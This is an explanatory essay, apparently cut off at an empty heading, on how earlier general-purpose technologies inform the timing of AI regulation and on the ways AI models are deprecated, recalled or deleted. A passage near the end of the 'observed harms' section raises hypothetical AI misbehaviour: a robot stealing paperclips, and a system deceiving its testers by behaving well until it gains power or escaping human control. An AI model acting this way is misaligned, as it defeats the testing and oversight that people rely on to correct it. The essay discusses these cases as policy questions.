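# What earlier general-purpose technologies suggest about governing AI, and how AI systems are retired

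## General-purpose technologies, the problem of timing, and what retiring an AI system means

A general-purpose technology is one that people use across most of the economy, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions. Steam power and electricity are the standard examples, and many economists now count artificial intelligence (AI) as another. People who argue about when to regulate AI often appeal to these earlier technologies, along with the internet and nuclear power, but draw opposite lessons from them. Some conclude that governments can wait until harms appear and then write rules to address them. Others answer that by then so much else will depend on the technology that changing it would be too disruptive.

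Much of this disagreement depends on how hard it is to withdraw a technology already in use. A government that can withdraw it easily loses little by waiting. AI companies already retire models several times a year, so there is some experience to draw on, although "retire" can mean several different things.

### What makes a technology general-purpose

The usual account of general-purpose technologies comes from *General Purpose Technologies* (1995), by the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg. According to Ding and Dafoe's *Engines of power* (2023), a study of electricity's effect on warfare, economists and historians now largely agree that these technologies have three features. They are pervasive, with a wide variety of uses across a wide range of sectors. They have great scope for continual improvement. They also have strong complementarities with other technologies, meaning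 that their full benefits arrive only when people redesign the things around them, which leads to new inventions. Factories, for instance, gained most from electricity once better machine tools let a separate motor drive each machine. Ding and Dafoe don't count aircraft engines as a general-purpose technology because their range of uses is narrow, although they improve steadily and work closely with other technologies.

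The case for counting AI as a general-purpose technology rests on evidence that it is widely used, keeps improving and leads to further inventions. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) examines generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request. Surveys of AI use differ widely. The US Census Bureau found about 17 per cent of American firms using AI in March 2026, while the consultancy McKinsey, whose respondents lean towards large corporations, found 88 per cent in November 2025. Half of American workers had used AI at work by the end of 2025, but only 13 per cent did so daily. The figures on improvement are more consistent. The cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months through 2024, and the price of computing on graphics chips fell by about 24 per cent a year for 17 years. Baily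 and colleagues cite coding assistants, robot controllers and agents (programs that pursue a goal over many steps) as further inventions. They call the evidence as a whole "suggestive". *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?* (2025), a working paper from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reaches much the same conclusion.

Bresnahan, who helped develop the concept of a general-purpose technology, was more reserved. In *What innovation paths for AI to become a GPT?* (2024), he observed that the early commercial uses of AI were extremely profitable but narrow, and argued that AI would need further innovations before it became general-purpose across many sectors. Adoption since then has weakened this reservation, but the low share of daily users at the end of 2025 suggests that it still partly applied.

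Critics of the concept question whether the category is useful. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, treat the economic historian Alexander Field as representative of this view. Field observed that the cotton gin had large effects despite having only one purpose, while the felt-tipped pen has many purposes but hardly any effect on productivity, which suggests that generality is a poor guide to importance. Historians have also argued that the theorists got their examples wrong. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg had suggested that the steam engine's general function was to supply rotary motion, but early engines moved back and forth, and people had known for centuries how to convert one kind of motion into the other.

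Bekar and colleagues accept the correction about steam but defend the class. They think economists should define a general-purpose technology by its characteristics and then investigate its effect on growth. They list six characteristics instead of three, and one of the additions, the absence of close substitutes, excludes the felt-tipped pen. They concede the example of the cotton gin, since the theory allows for important inventions of other kinds. They also concede that the boundary is a matter of degree, as it is between capital-intensive and labour-intensive industries. This seems a fair defence of the concept for growth theory. It is less useful to anyone who wants the label to settle a policy question, because a class with unclear boundaries and varied members has no single history of regulation. Nuclear power, which comes up constantly in debates about AI, is hard to fit into the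 class at all, because its main product is electricity, which coal, gas and falling water also supply. Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?*, would instead describe AI as a "large technical system", a term historians use for interlocking networks such as electricity grids.

Another item on the list of six matters more for timing, which is that general-purpose technologies start out crude and often have a narrow range of uses. Bekar and colleagues judge that the electronic computer was clearly not general-purpose in 1950 and clearly was by 1990, with no agreed date in between. The wide reach of computers and the internet came as a surprise. Hydrogen fuel cells had much of the same potential, but engineers have not made them efficient enough to spread. Economic effects can also lag. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) cites the economic historian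 Nicholas Crafts's finding that the gains from steam came only after 1830, because the sectors that used it early were a small part of the British economy. A regulator therefore may not know whether a young technology will prove to be general-purpose, let alone what it will do.

### Collingridge's control dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, built a theory on this difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Croy (1996) reconstructs the argument in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know that it has or will have them, and be able to change the technology. These two conditions tend to hold at different times. Early on, people can change the technology but don't know enough about its consequences to justify doing so. Later the consequences are plain, but "control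 has become costly and slow", in Collingridge's words.

His example was the motor car. In 1908 it would have been easy to alter how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the changes in social life. By 1980 these effects were common knowledge and very hard to undo.

According to the law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a technology's effects are hard to know early because the technology is still changing, and its effects appear only as people build it into products, deploy it widely and embed it in social and economic life. This problem is worse for general-purpose technologies. Ding and Dafoe argue that the effects of such technologies on warfare are very hard to foresee because they arrive through many separate applications and often through long causal chains. Control becomes difficult later because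 technologies grow to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. Collingridge called this entrenchment. For example, a town whose shops and workplaces are all laid out for drivers cannot remove its cars without rebuilding much else.

Most attempts to escape the dilemma have tried to improve prediction. Collingridge thought this was hopeless because planners cannot list a new technology's possible outcomes and give each a probability, as decision theorists usually assume they can. He focused instead on the other half of the dilemma, the difficulty of changing a technology later. He advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, where mistakes can be found quickly and at little expense, do little damage, and take little time or money to fix.

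Collingridge's advice went beyond watching for mistakes and keeping decisions easy to correct, though later writers often reduce it to that. Genus and Stirling make this point in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018) and describe related strategies of his that writers on responsible innovation undervalue. Collingridge used the term "control cost" for the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision. Where nobody knows that cost beforehand, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because less money is wasted if the project is abandoned. He also preferred many small units to a few very large ones, and keeping several technical options alive to relying on one. He saw long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure as warning signs of an inflexible technology, and found them in nuclear power, the US space shuttle and high-rise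 housing built from prefabricated parts.

Croy objects that ease of correction costs money, as Collingridge himself admitted, so anyone who uses this remedy must decide how much to spend on it. That depends on how likely and how severe mistakes will be, which Collingridge said nobody could predict. In 1908 no one could have priced a system for monitoring exhaust fumes. Mistakes may also turn out to be rare or trivial, and in urgent work, such as the search for a treatment for AIDS, a less flexible route may be the reasonable choice.

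Croy himself thinks that knowledge comes by degrees. The consequences of the electric car in 1990 were far easier to forecast than those of the petrol car in 1908, and most technologies fall somewhere between complete ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. He would have people develop some options that are easy to correct, but would not require every option to be. His objection succeeds against the strict version of Collingridge's position, which gives no weight to prediction. It does not refute the more modest advice that planners should estimate, before committing themselves, how hard a technology would be to correct as well as how likely it is to cause harm.

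### What ending an AI system can mean

Applying that advice to AI requires knowing what correction would involve. A model is a trained AI program, and its weights are the stored numbers that make it work. An AI system is a product or service built around one or more models, together with its data, software and users. Retiring a model or a system can mean several things.

| Term | What happens | What remains |
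|---|---|---|
| Deprecation | The provider announces that it will stop offering a model, usually with a date and a replacement | The model, which works as before until that date |
| Retirement | The provider ends the service as planned, and requests to the model fail | The weights, if the provider keeps them |
| Withdrawal (EU law) | A measure aims to keep a system in the supply chain from reaching the market | Systems that users already have |
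| Recall (EU law) | A measure aims to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use | The provider's own copy |
| Decommissioning | The owner stops a system, removes access, deals with its data and records, and replaces what it did | Whatever records the owner keeps |
| Emergency shutdown | An operator stops a running system at once | Usually everything needed to restart it |
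| Deletion of weights | The holder erases the stored numbers | Any copies in other hands |

Companies do not use these words consistently. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, lists each model on its *Model deprecations* page as active, legacy, deprecated or retired. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, became deprecated on November 23, 2026, and Anthropic plans to retire it on January 22, 2027, after which requests to it will return an error. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls the last stage "shutdown". This means only that the model no longer accepts requests through the standard API, the interface other companies' software uses to reach it, and does not imply an emergency. Some customers may be able to keep using the model by paying for dedicated capacity. Anthropic's dates likewise cover only the platforms it operates. Amazon and Google set their own schedules for some of the Claude models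 they host, so a model can be retired on one platform and still available on another.

The legal terms "withdrawal" and "recall" come from the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives their definitions, which the 2026 amendments to *Article 3* left unchanged. Withdrawal applies to systems that have yet to reach the market, and recall to systems that deployers (the businesses and public bodies that use them) already have. Both definitions refer to AI systems, but under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose AI model restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The difference between systems and models matters little when a model runs only on its provider's computers, because the provider can disable it. It matters more for an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download. Recall is defined by what a measure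 aims to achieve, so under that wording a provider could carry out a recall in good faith while thousands of copies kept running.

The difference between ending a service and deleting a model's weights also matters, because a provider that keeps the weights can reverse a retirement that proves to be a mistake. Collingridge recommended this kind of reversible decision. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models for the long term, and hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. It also keeps reports that include interviews with a model about its own retirement. But a thief could steal the saved weights, or later management could put the model back into service. If the provider withdrew a model because it was dangerous, ending the service may not be enough, and deleting the weights removes the danger only if the provider holds every copy.

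### Why timing and retirement belong together

A simple example shows how the cost of withdrawing a technology affects when to regulate it. Suppose a technology yields benefits worth 10 in each of two periods. With probability 0.2 it proves harmful, and the government must withdraw it before the second period begins. The government can restrict the technology at the outset, for instance by making every user keep an older method in working order. This costs 6 in the first period and makes withdrawal free. Or the government can wait and, if the harm appears, incur the reversal cost R, which is everything people lose or spend when the government withdraws a technology already in use.

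Restrict early: (10 − 6) + 0.8 × 10 = 12

Wait: 10 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2R = 18 − 0.2R

Waiting is better only if 18 − 0.2R exceeds 12, that is, if R is below 30. These numbers make a strong case for waiting, since 30 is 1.5 times what the technology could yield in both periods together. The case weakens quickly as the odds change, and with a probability of 0.5 the threshold drops to 12.

The general rule is to wait if the probability of withdrawal, multiplied by R, is less than the loss from early restriction. The second-period benefit appears on both sides and cancels. The size of AI's future benefits therefore affects the choice only to the extent that early rules would sacrifice some of them. Someone who expects enormous benefits may still favour early rules if the loss from those rules is small.

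R is close to Collingridge's control cost, and the 6 is the loss accepted to make the decision easy to correct. Croy's objection applies again here, because the rule gives no answer without some estimate of the probability. A planner who lacks one has to compare R with the loss from restriction by intuition.

The example leaves out any harm that occurs before withdrawal. If the technology, when it proves harmful, does damage worth 20 in the first period that early restriction would have prevented, this damage adds to R and the threshold falls from 30 to 10. A government might also withdraw the technology only from its most dangerous uses, which costs less than full withdrawal and makes waiting more attractive. Or it might attempt full withdrawal and fail, as it could with an open-weight model, and the harm would then continue into the second period regardless of how much the attempt cost.

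The biggest reason to doubt the result is uncertainty about R. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that R is 10 and a 10 per cent chance that it is 300. The most likely value is far below the threshold, but the average is 39, which is high enough to favour early restriction. R also tends to rise as people come to depend on the technology, which two fixed periods cannot represent, though formal economic models of timing can.

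The cost of routine retirements may be a poor guide to what it would cost if a government withdrew a whole class of models as dangerous. When Anthropic deprecates a model, it recommends a replacement, so customers pay mainly for testing and software changes. A government might have no replacement to offer, and nobody has yet had to pay for a withdrawal of that kind.

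## The case for letting rules follow observed harms

If a technology spreads slowly, a government can see what problems early users have before most people adopt it. It can then base its rules on evidence while changing course is still easy. People who favour this approach expect AI to spread slowly, as steam and electricity did, and would regulate particular uses once they prove harmful.

The fullest statement of the view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and expect its effects to unfold over decades. The word does not mean unimportant, since they also apply it to electricity and the internet. They present this view of AI's future as the median outcome, not a certainty, and exclude military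 AI. They want governments to gather evidence and strengthen defences before harm occurs, but object to limits on who may build or release powerful models.

### From invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages of AI progress that people often treat as one. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate these stages.

| Stage | What happens | Example | What slows it |
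|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop methods that make AI more capable | Large language models, which generate text | Computing costs, and crowding around popular ideas |
| Innovation | Developers turn methods into products | An AI code editor | The gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably |
| Adoption | A person, team or firm decides to use a product | Individuals making simple apps with AI | The time people need to change their habits and learn the risks |
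| Diffusion | Use spreads through society | The redesign of factories around electric motors | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

They think both benefits and harms come mainly from deployment, so the speed of invention matters less than it seems. They also think the stages after invention would stay slow even if methods improved arbitrarily fast.

Safety is one reason AI is adopted slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. "Against Predictive Optimization" lists about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most relied on simple statistical techniques that were decades old. More complex models are harder to test. For example, a tool for predicting sepsis from the hospital software company Epic did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already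 prescribed antibiotics, which are a treatment for sepsis, so in the tests it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already begun to treat.

Developers also have to learn from real use, which takes time where errors can do serious harm. The program AlphaZero learned to play chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because safety limited how far developers could expand road testing at each step. Much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so developers may have to repeat this learning in every sector, and sometimes in every firm. Even a free, widely available product changes little until people reorganise their work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

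These delays give regulators time to respond. The essay's example of a harm that led to new rules is the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in American share prices in which automated trading probably played a part. Regulators responded with curbs, including circuit breakers that halt trading. Narayanan and Kapoor would have regulators do the same for AI as consequential new uses appear.

### The electric motor in the factory

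The main historical support for slow diffusion comes from the economic historian Paul David. When David (1990) wrote *The Dynamo and the Computer*, economists were puzzled that heavy investment in computers had produced so little measured productivity growth. He argued that an observer in 1900 could have said the same of electricity.

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the factory power system that had to change. In a typical nineteenth-century factory, a single steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The whole network turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop the factory.

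The first electric factories kept this arrangement. In 1895, motors at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, stood in the basement near the engines they had replaced, and one drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. Engineers then tried "group drive", in which a motor turned a short shaft for a cluster of machines. They could do without shafts only with "unit drive", which gave each machine its own motor. Factories could then be light, single-storey buildings with machines placed in the order the work required, and a repair in one section no longer stopped the others.

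In 1899, two decades after the invention of the light bulb, electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power that drove factory machinery in the United States. By David's account, they reached half roughly two decades later. The large gains in productivity came abruptly in the 1920s, some forty years after the first central power stations. According to figures that Devine reproduces, output per hour of work in American manufacturing rose by 12 per cent between 1909 and 1919, and by 72 per cent over the next ten years. The figures also show that output per unit of capital halved between 1879 and 1919, then rose by about half over the next decade.

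*The Dynamo & the Computer*, an unsigned online summary of David's paper, lists his reasons for the delay. Owners had no reason to scrap steam-powered plants that still worked, so the new designs appeared first in growing industries such as tobacco and transport equipment. Group drive left old engines and belts idle, which made capital look less productive. Architects and electrical engineers had to learn the new designs site by site, and power from utilities became cheap enough only after about 1914. David found that growth in electric motor capacity could account statistically for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s. This does not prove that motors caused the acceleration, because firms that installed them were often rebuilding their factories too, and David argued that the rebuilding mattered. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies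 and Surges in Productivity*, likewise attribute the surge to a new way of organising factories around electric power.

It is less clear how far the timetable applies to AI. The wearing out of old factories set the pace for electricity, but software needs no new building, so it could spread faster. David saw a reason to expect slower adoption instead. A firm's data and procedures do not wear out as machinery does, so nothing forces the firm to replace them.

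Crafts found that the gains from steam were smaller and came later than historians had believed, which fits the general pattern of delay. But Kishtainy, who reports this finding, adds that the gains from computing came faster than those from steam, and expects AI's to come faster than those of earlier general-purpose technologies. If the lag shortens each time, the history supports expecting some delay, but not another forty years.

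Ding and Dafoe found a similar delay in armed forces, where electricity took many decades to spread after the invention of the dynamo in 1866. It eventually affected communications, fortifications, transport and the control of weapons, and it raised the industrial output on which armies depend. How much a country gained depended on its civilian electrical industry. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but its electricity output per head did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930, and it could not exploit electrification as Britain did. Yet Russia kept pace with Britain in adopting submarines, a much narrower technology. Although the broad transformation was slow, a single military use could arrive early, even in a country with little electrical industry. A slow overall transformation therefore gives regulators little reassurance about any one dangerous use of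 AI.

### Why its holders prefer resilience to limits on development

Narayanan and Kapoor call policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI "nonproliferation", a term from nuclear arms control. These policies include licences to build models, export controls on chips and bans on open-weight models. They prefer "resilience", which means acting beforehand so that society can limit the damage when something goes wrong.

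Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model can lack the information needed to distinguish harmful requests from legitimate ones. Someone who wants to trick a company's employee into giving up a password might ask a model to write a persuasive email. The request doesn't show whether the email is for marketing or fraud, and only the attacker knows how it will be used. A model that refused all such requests would be useless to honest people, so they consider email filters, browsers that block malicious sites, and staff training better defences. They apply the same reasoning to biological weapons, where they would screen orders for dangerous materials.

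They also think nonproliferation would fail. Knowledge of how to build capable models is widespread and training costs keep falling, so governments would need ever harsher measures to keep control. If a few approved suppliers served everyone, a flaw in one model would expose all the products built on it. In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they argue that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain and which nuclear weapons require. By their estimate, publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best, so limits on access could give governments only a few months, which they should use to improve defences.

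The simple calculation of whether to wait requires a probability of harm, which Narayanan and Kapoor would decline to give. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, but catastrophic AI risks have no comparable record, and forecasters' guesses differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor would have governments choose policies that help, or at least do no harm, whichever forecast is right. Most of the policies they list do this, including early warning systems, whistleblower protection, mandatory incident reporting and more technical expertise in government.

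Their support for open-weight models conflicts with Collingridge's preference for decisions that are easy to correct. They acknowledge that open release could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, if one were ever built, and recommend proceeding cautiously and being ready to change course. But a change of course could stop only later releases.

A more practical weakness is that resilience requires governments to act. If they reject limits on development and also neglect defences, they are simply waiting for harms to occur. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe the American record as underwhelming, and note that by May 2026 the federal government had taken no concrete action even on measures both sides support, such as transparency and auditing requirements.

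### What early rules can cost

Brian Williamson, a consultant on telecom and technology policy, makes the argument from history more directly in an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). He writes that regulators of steam and electricity waited until the dangers of specific applications became visible, and that meanwhile the technologies raised productivity, incomes and life expectancy. Regulators wrote rules for problems such as railway safety rather than for steam in general, and those rules remained useful when diesel and electric trains replaced steam. Williamson gives no dates, and the strength of his argument depends on how much harm occurred before the rules were introduced.

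He also argues that regulators should compare AI with what it replaces. Human decisions are often mistaken or discriminatory, so a rule that applies only to AI may keep a worse method in use. Concerns about mass surveillance call for a surveillance law that applies whether people or machines search the records. Early warnings may also come from interested parties. In the late 1880s Thomas Edison and George Westinghouse, who backed rival forms of electric current, staged public demonstrations about the safety of each system.

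Narayanan and Kapoor add that early rules can write the wrong categories into law. A government might label all AI in insurance or hiring "high-risk", although some tasks in those fields are as harmless as reading text from a scanned form. They also argue that regulation can help a technology spread. A US law passed in 2000 that made electronic signatures valid helped online commerce grow, and clear federal rules for small drones in 2016 led to a rapid rise in their use.

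Their 2026 essay cites encryption as a warning. The US government restricted exports of encryption software, criminally investigated a programmer who had released some, and proposed a way for officials to read private messages. Court rulings and executive decisions later removed these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The case shows that officials can badly underestimate a technology's benefits, but also that they can withdraw a mistaken rule, which limits the harm of regulating too early.

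### Faster capabilities, the same bottlenecks

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that AI methods were improving as fast as test scores implied, but their position on this has since changed. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announces a new research organisation, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They call advanced AI transformative and take seriously the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. They want to measure progress towards it for early warning.

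Kapoor and colleagues still think that human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects. They want to take seriously both AI's potential and the bottlenecks that slow its effects. This is the "missing quadrant" on a chart that scores how seriously people take each. Many AI company leaders, and some of their strongest critics, score high on potential and low on bottlenecks, so they expect superintelligence to overcome obstacles. Defenders of existing professions and procedures score low on potential and high on bottlenecks.

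Kapoor and colleagues base part of their case on a growing gap in AI performance between tasks whose results are easy to check, where AI has improved rapidly, and long, open-ended tasks. In their first tests of whether AI agents could conduct open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. This result applies to the agents of 2026 and may not hold for later ones. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests as models improve.

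Their wish to reform institutions complicates the argument about timing. Even if AI speeds up drug discovery, clinical trials will still take years, so they ask how to make testing faster. Faster trials could save lives, but slow trials are one of the bottlenecks that give regulators time. Governments that succeed in promoting diffusion can rely less on its being slow.

### The two assumptions

This view assumes that diffusion is slow, so that adoption stays easy to reverse while evidence accumulates. It also assumes that the harms are limited and correctable, so that society can tolerate them while it learns from them.

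The evidence for slow diffusion is good for past technologies, but most of it concerns benefits. David measured how long electricity took to raise productivity, which is weak evidence of how soon it began to injure people. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that very rapid adoption could prevent regulators from acting in time. In 2025 they had seen no such rapid adoption in consequential tasks, and they proposed tracking adoption rates as a test. They also concede that attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adopt a technology, so for deliberate misuse their case depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more.

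The early internet partly supports that reply. Computer worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Defenders caught up through better software, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws, without restricting access to computers. But Narayanan and Kapoor think earlier government action would plausibly have reduced the damage.

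Harms are easier to correct when people can trace their causes. When a self-driving car crashes, investigators can usually establish what failed, and the company has reason to be careful because it could lose its licence. Researchers still dispute how social media's recommendation algorithms have affected society, and regulators have been slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble self-driving cars and others to resemble social media, so they want evidence gathered early.

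Time alone may not bring a remedy, either. Kishtainy cites the economic historian Robert Allen's finding that real wages in Britain stagnated during the first decades of the Industrial Revolution while output per worker rose. Wages caught up with productivity growth only after the middle of the nineteenth century, too late for many of the hand-loom weavers whose trade the power loom destroyed.

The assumption matters most for irreversible harms, such as an AI system escaping human control. Narayanan and Kapoor call this risk speculative, meaning that further research might show it to be zero. They expect organisations to test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. If a robot stole paperclips when told to fetch them quickly, they expect it would soon be shut down and redesigned. A system might instead deceive its testers by behaving well until it had more power. Narayanan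 and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem that developers can detect and fix, partly with the help of AI. If developers failed to detect it, a rule written after the harm would come too late.

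## The case for setting rules before a technology is entrenched

People who favour waiting to set rules usually make an exception for irreversible harms. Those who want early rules think this exception covers far more than disasters, because entrenchment, as Collingridge called it, can make even everyday uses of a technology too hard to change.

### How early choices harden

Economists call it path dependence when early, sometimes accidental events decide which technology prevails. W. Brian Arthur published the best-known model in 1989. A simple version has two rival technologies, A and B. Half of all users get a benefit of 10 from A and 8 from B, and the other half get the reverse. Every user also gains 0.1 for each earlier user of the same technology, because a popular technology has more trained staff, spare parts and compatible products. Users arrive in random order and at first choose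 whichever suits them. If chance puts B more than 20 users ahead, even people who would otherwise prefer A benefit more from B, so everyone chooses B from then on. Sooner or later one technology gets such a lead, but nobody can predict which.

Delay also increases the subsidy needed to change course. When B leads by 30 users, a subsidy of just over 1 will persuade the next person who prefers A to choose A, but when B leads by 200, the subsidy has to exceed 18.

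Technologies become entrenched in several ways. A firm that already owns a factory compares the full price of a new one with only the running costs of the old, so it tends to keep what it has, as the owners of steam-powered plants did. Products that must work together need a common standard, and a firm that abandons it alone makes products that don't work with anyone else's. Workers learn the methods employers use, and employers buy the equipment workers know. In 1985 the economist Paul David used this process to explain why the QWERTY keyboard had lasted. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that there was little good evidence that any rival layout was better. Their objection matters because an entrenched technology is a policy problem only if people would be better off without it.

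Firms also acquire a political stake in the status quo. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, describes policymakers as racing a new interest group, since an industry gains political standing as it grows. The historian Thomas Hughes, who studied the growth of electricity networks, called the combined effect technological momentum. A mature system has its own engineers, university courses and suppliers, and shapes society more than society shapes it. Hughes thought people could still redirect such a system, but only with much more effort.

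AI could become entrenched in the same way. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) cites research on nuclear power, where military needs drove the early choice of technology and left later builders with designs that might not have been chosen for safety or efficiency. Gans fears that AI developers will concentrate on a few designs, leaving regulators with no practical alternative if those prove harmful. He favours funding research on other designs while one dominates, much as Collingridge advised keeping several technical options alive.

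### Why the California report starts with disclosure

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) apply this reasoning to frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day. Governor Gavin Newsom asked for the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a state bill on the safety of such models. Bommasani and colleagues do not support any particular law, but they argue that governments should use evidence from history, simulations and tests, as well as from harms that have already happened.

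The internet is an example of a missed opportunity to secure a technology early. The US Department of Defense built the early network for a small community whose members trusted one another. Researchers soon saw the danger, and a 1976 article documented 339 computer-related crimes from 1974, with an average loss of $544,000. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program that he meant only to count the machines on the network. It compromised 5 to 10 per cent of them within a day, and he could not stop it. The government prosecuted Morris but did not fix the underlying weaknesses. By 2002 commercial providers, private operators and governments relied on the network, and the chance to secure its foundations had passed.

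The sequence fits path dependence well, but the cost of the delay is unclear. Bommasani and colleagues put it at millions of dollars a year, but then cite consumer losses of 0.9 to 4.1 per cent of GDP, which would be hundreds of billions of dollars for the United States. They also do not show that engineers could have built a more secure network without losing the openness that made it useful.

The other two main cases, tobacco and energy, concern companies that hid what they knew. Studies in the 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer, and the tobacco companies' own research confirmed the link. The companies paid for public statements that stressed doubt, and lobbied for the mild one-line warning that American cigarette packets carried from 1966. In 1998 the four largest companies settled with 52 state and territory attorneys general, at an estimated cost of $200 billion to $240 billion over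 the first 25 years. A 1968 study for the American Petroleum Institute, an energy industry trade body, linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures, melting ice caps and rising seas. ExxonMobil's researchers later modelled global warming fairly accurately, while the company publicly described such projections as uncertain.

Cigarettes and oil were entrenched long before these disputes, so neither case tests early regulation. They do qualify Collingridge's account, in which nobody knows a technology's effects early on. In both cases, the companies knew a good deal that the public did not. A law can quickly reduce that kind of ignorance by requiring companies to disclose what they know.

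This is why Bommasani and colleagues put transparency first. AI developers know more about their models than anyone else does, but publish little of what they know. In the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores major developers on their disclosures, the average score was 34 per cent for training data, 31 per cent for measures against risk and 15 per cent for effects after release. Better information would show governments whether they need stricter rules. The tobacco case also shows that companies can distort evidence that is already public, so Bommasani and colleagues want checks on developers' claims by outside experts, legal protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harms after release. They think the opportunity to set such rules may not last. They are unsure whether warnings of extreme risks are right, but if they are, inaction now would be extremely harmful.

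Narayanan and Kapoor, who advocate resilience, support disclosure too. California has since passed SB 53. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) cites the law as evidence that American states are regulating frontier models while the federal government removes rules.

### What it costs to agree on standards late

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) compares four technologies to examine how different systems, and different countries' rules, come to work together. The study, which Google.org funded, concludes that connecting incompatible systems after they are established takes "exponentially more effort" than setting standards early.

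Nanomaterials are their clearest case. In 2011 the European Commission defined a nanomaterial as one in which at least half the particles measure between 1 and 100 nanometres. There was no agreed way to measure the particles, so laboratories classified identical materials differently. The NanoDefine project worked from 2013 to 2018 to solve the problem, analysing more than 40 measurement techniques. Environmental data caused similar trouble because European countries had built separate systems, and nearly 30 per cent of their datasets were unusable across borders. The EU's INSPIRE Directive of 2007 required common formats, which meant rebuilding much of what already existed. By contrast, twenty countries agreed on common telegraph standards in 1865, while their networks were still expanding.

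Faveri and colleagues do not measure how costs rise with delay, so "exponentially" is best read as "much". Even the telegraph agreement came after countries had built incompatible networks. INSPIRE shows that a detailed rule can become outdated. Its formats suited the static data of 2007, and the Netherlands later had to build costly software to connect them to live air-quality readings. On the internet, engineers developed the successful standards through trial and revision, while few people adopted OSI, a rival set that official bodies had designed from the top down. These cases support agreeing early on definitions and measurement methods much more than they support fixing technical details early.

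### Choosing a direction

Early policy can also influence what people build. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue in *Power and Progress* (2023) that societies choose the direction of technology, and that different choices benefit different people. They reject the assumption that machines that raise productivity will also raise wages. In their account, most people eventually gained from industrialisation partly because workers organised and forced owners to share the proceeds. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman examines their argument in *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026).

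Acemoglu and Johnson think companies have directed computing since the 1970s towards replacing and monitoring workers. American taxes encourage this, since a firm that buys automation equipment or software pays a fifth of the tax it would pay if it hired people for the same tasks. They would reduce that advantage, refuse patents for surveillance technology and tax digital advertising. They want developers to build AI that helps workers do more. A government could adopt these measures without knowing exactly what harm AI will do, which partly answers the complaint that early policy needs too much foresight. But the direction a technology will take is also hard to foresee. Acemoglu and Johnson note that an observer of the early computer revolution might have expected it to weaken big business and spread prosperity. Chesterman finds their programme vague in places.

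A local case suggests that early rules need not drive an industry away. In February 1977, after months of public meetings, Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed an ordinance on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. Residents had called for a biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections, which went beyond federal requirements. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts that the city then became a centre of biotechnology. The ordinance may have contributed little to this, since Harvard and MIT were already there, but it did not prevent it. The essay contrasts this case with the polygraph, or lie detector. An American court rejected polygraph evidence in the 1920s, but nobody controlled the device's use beyond the courtroom. By 1983 employers outside the federal government were using it more than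 a million times a year to screen people for jobs.

### Two models of learning about harm

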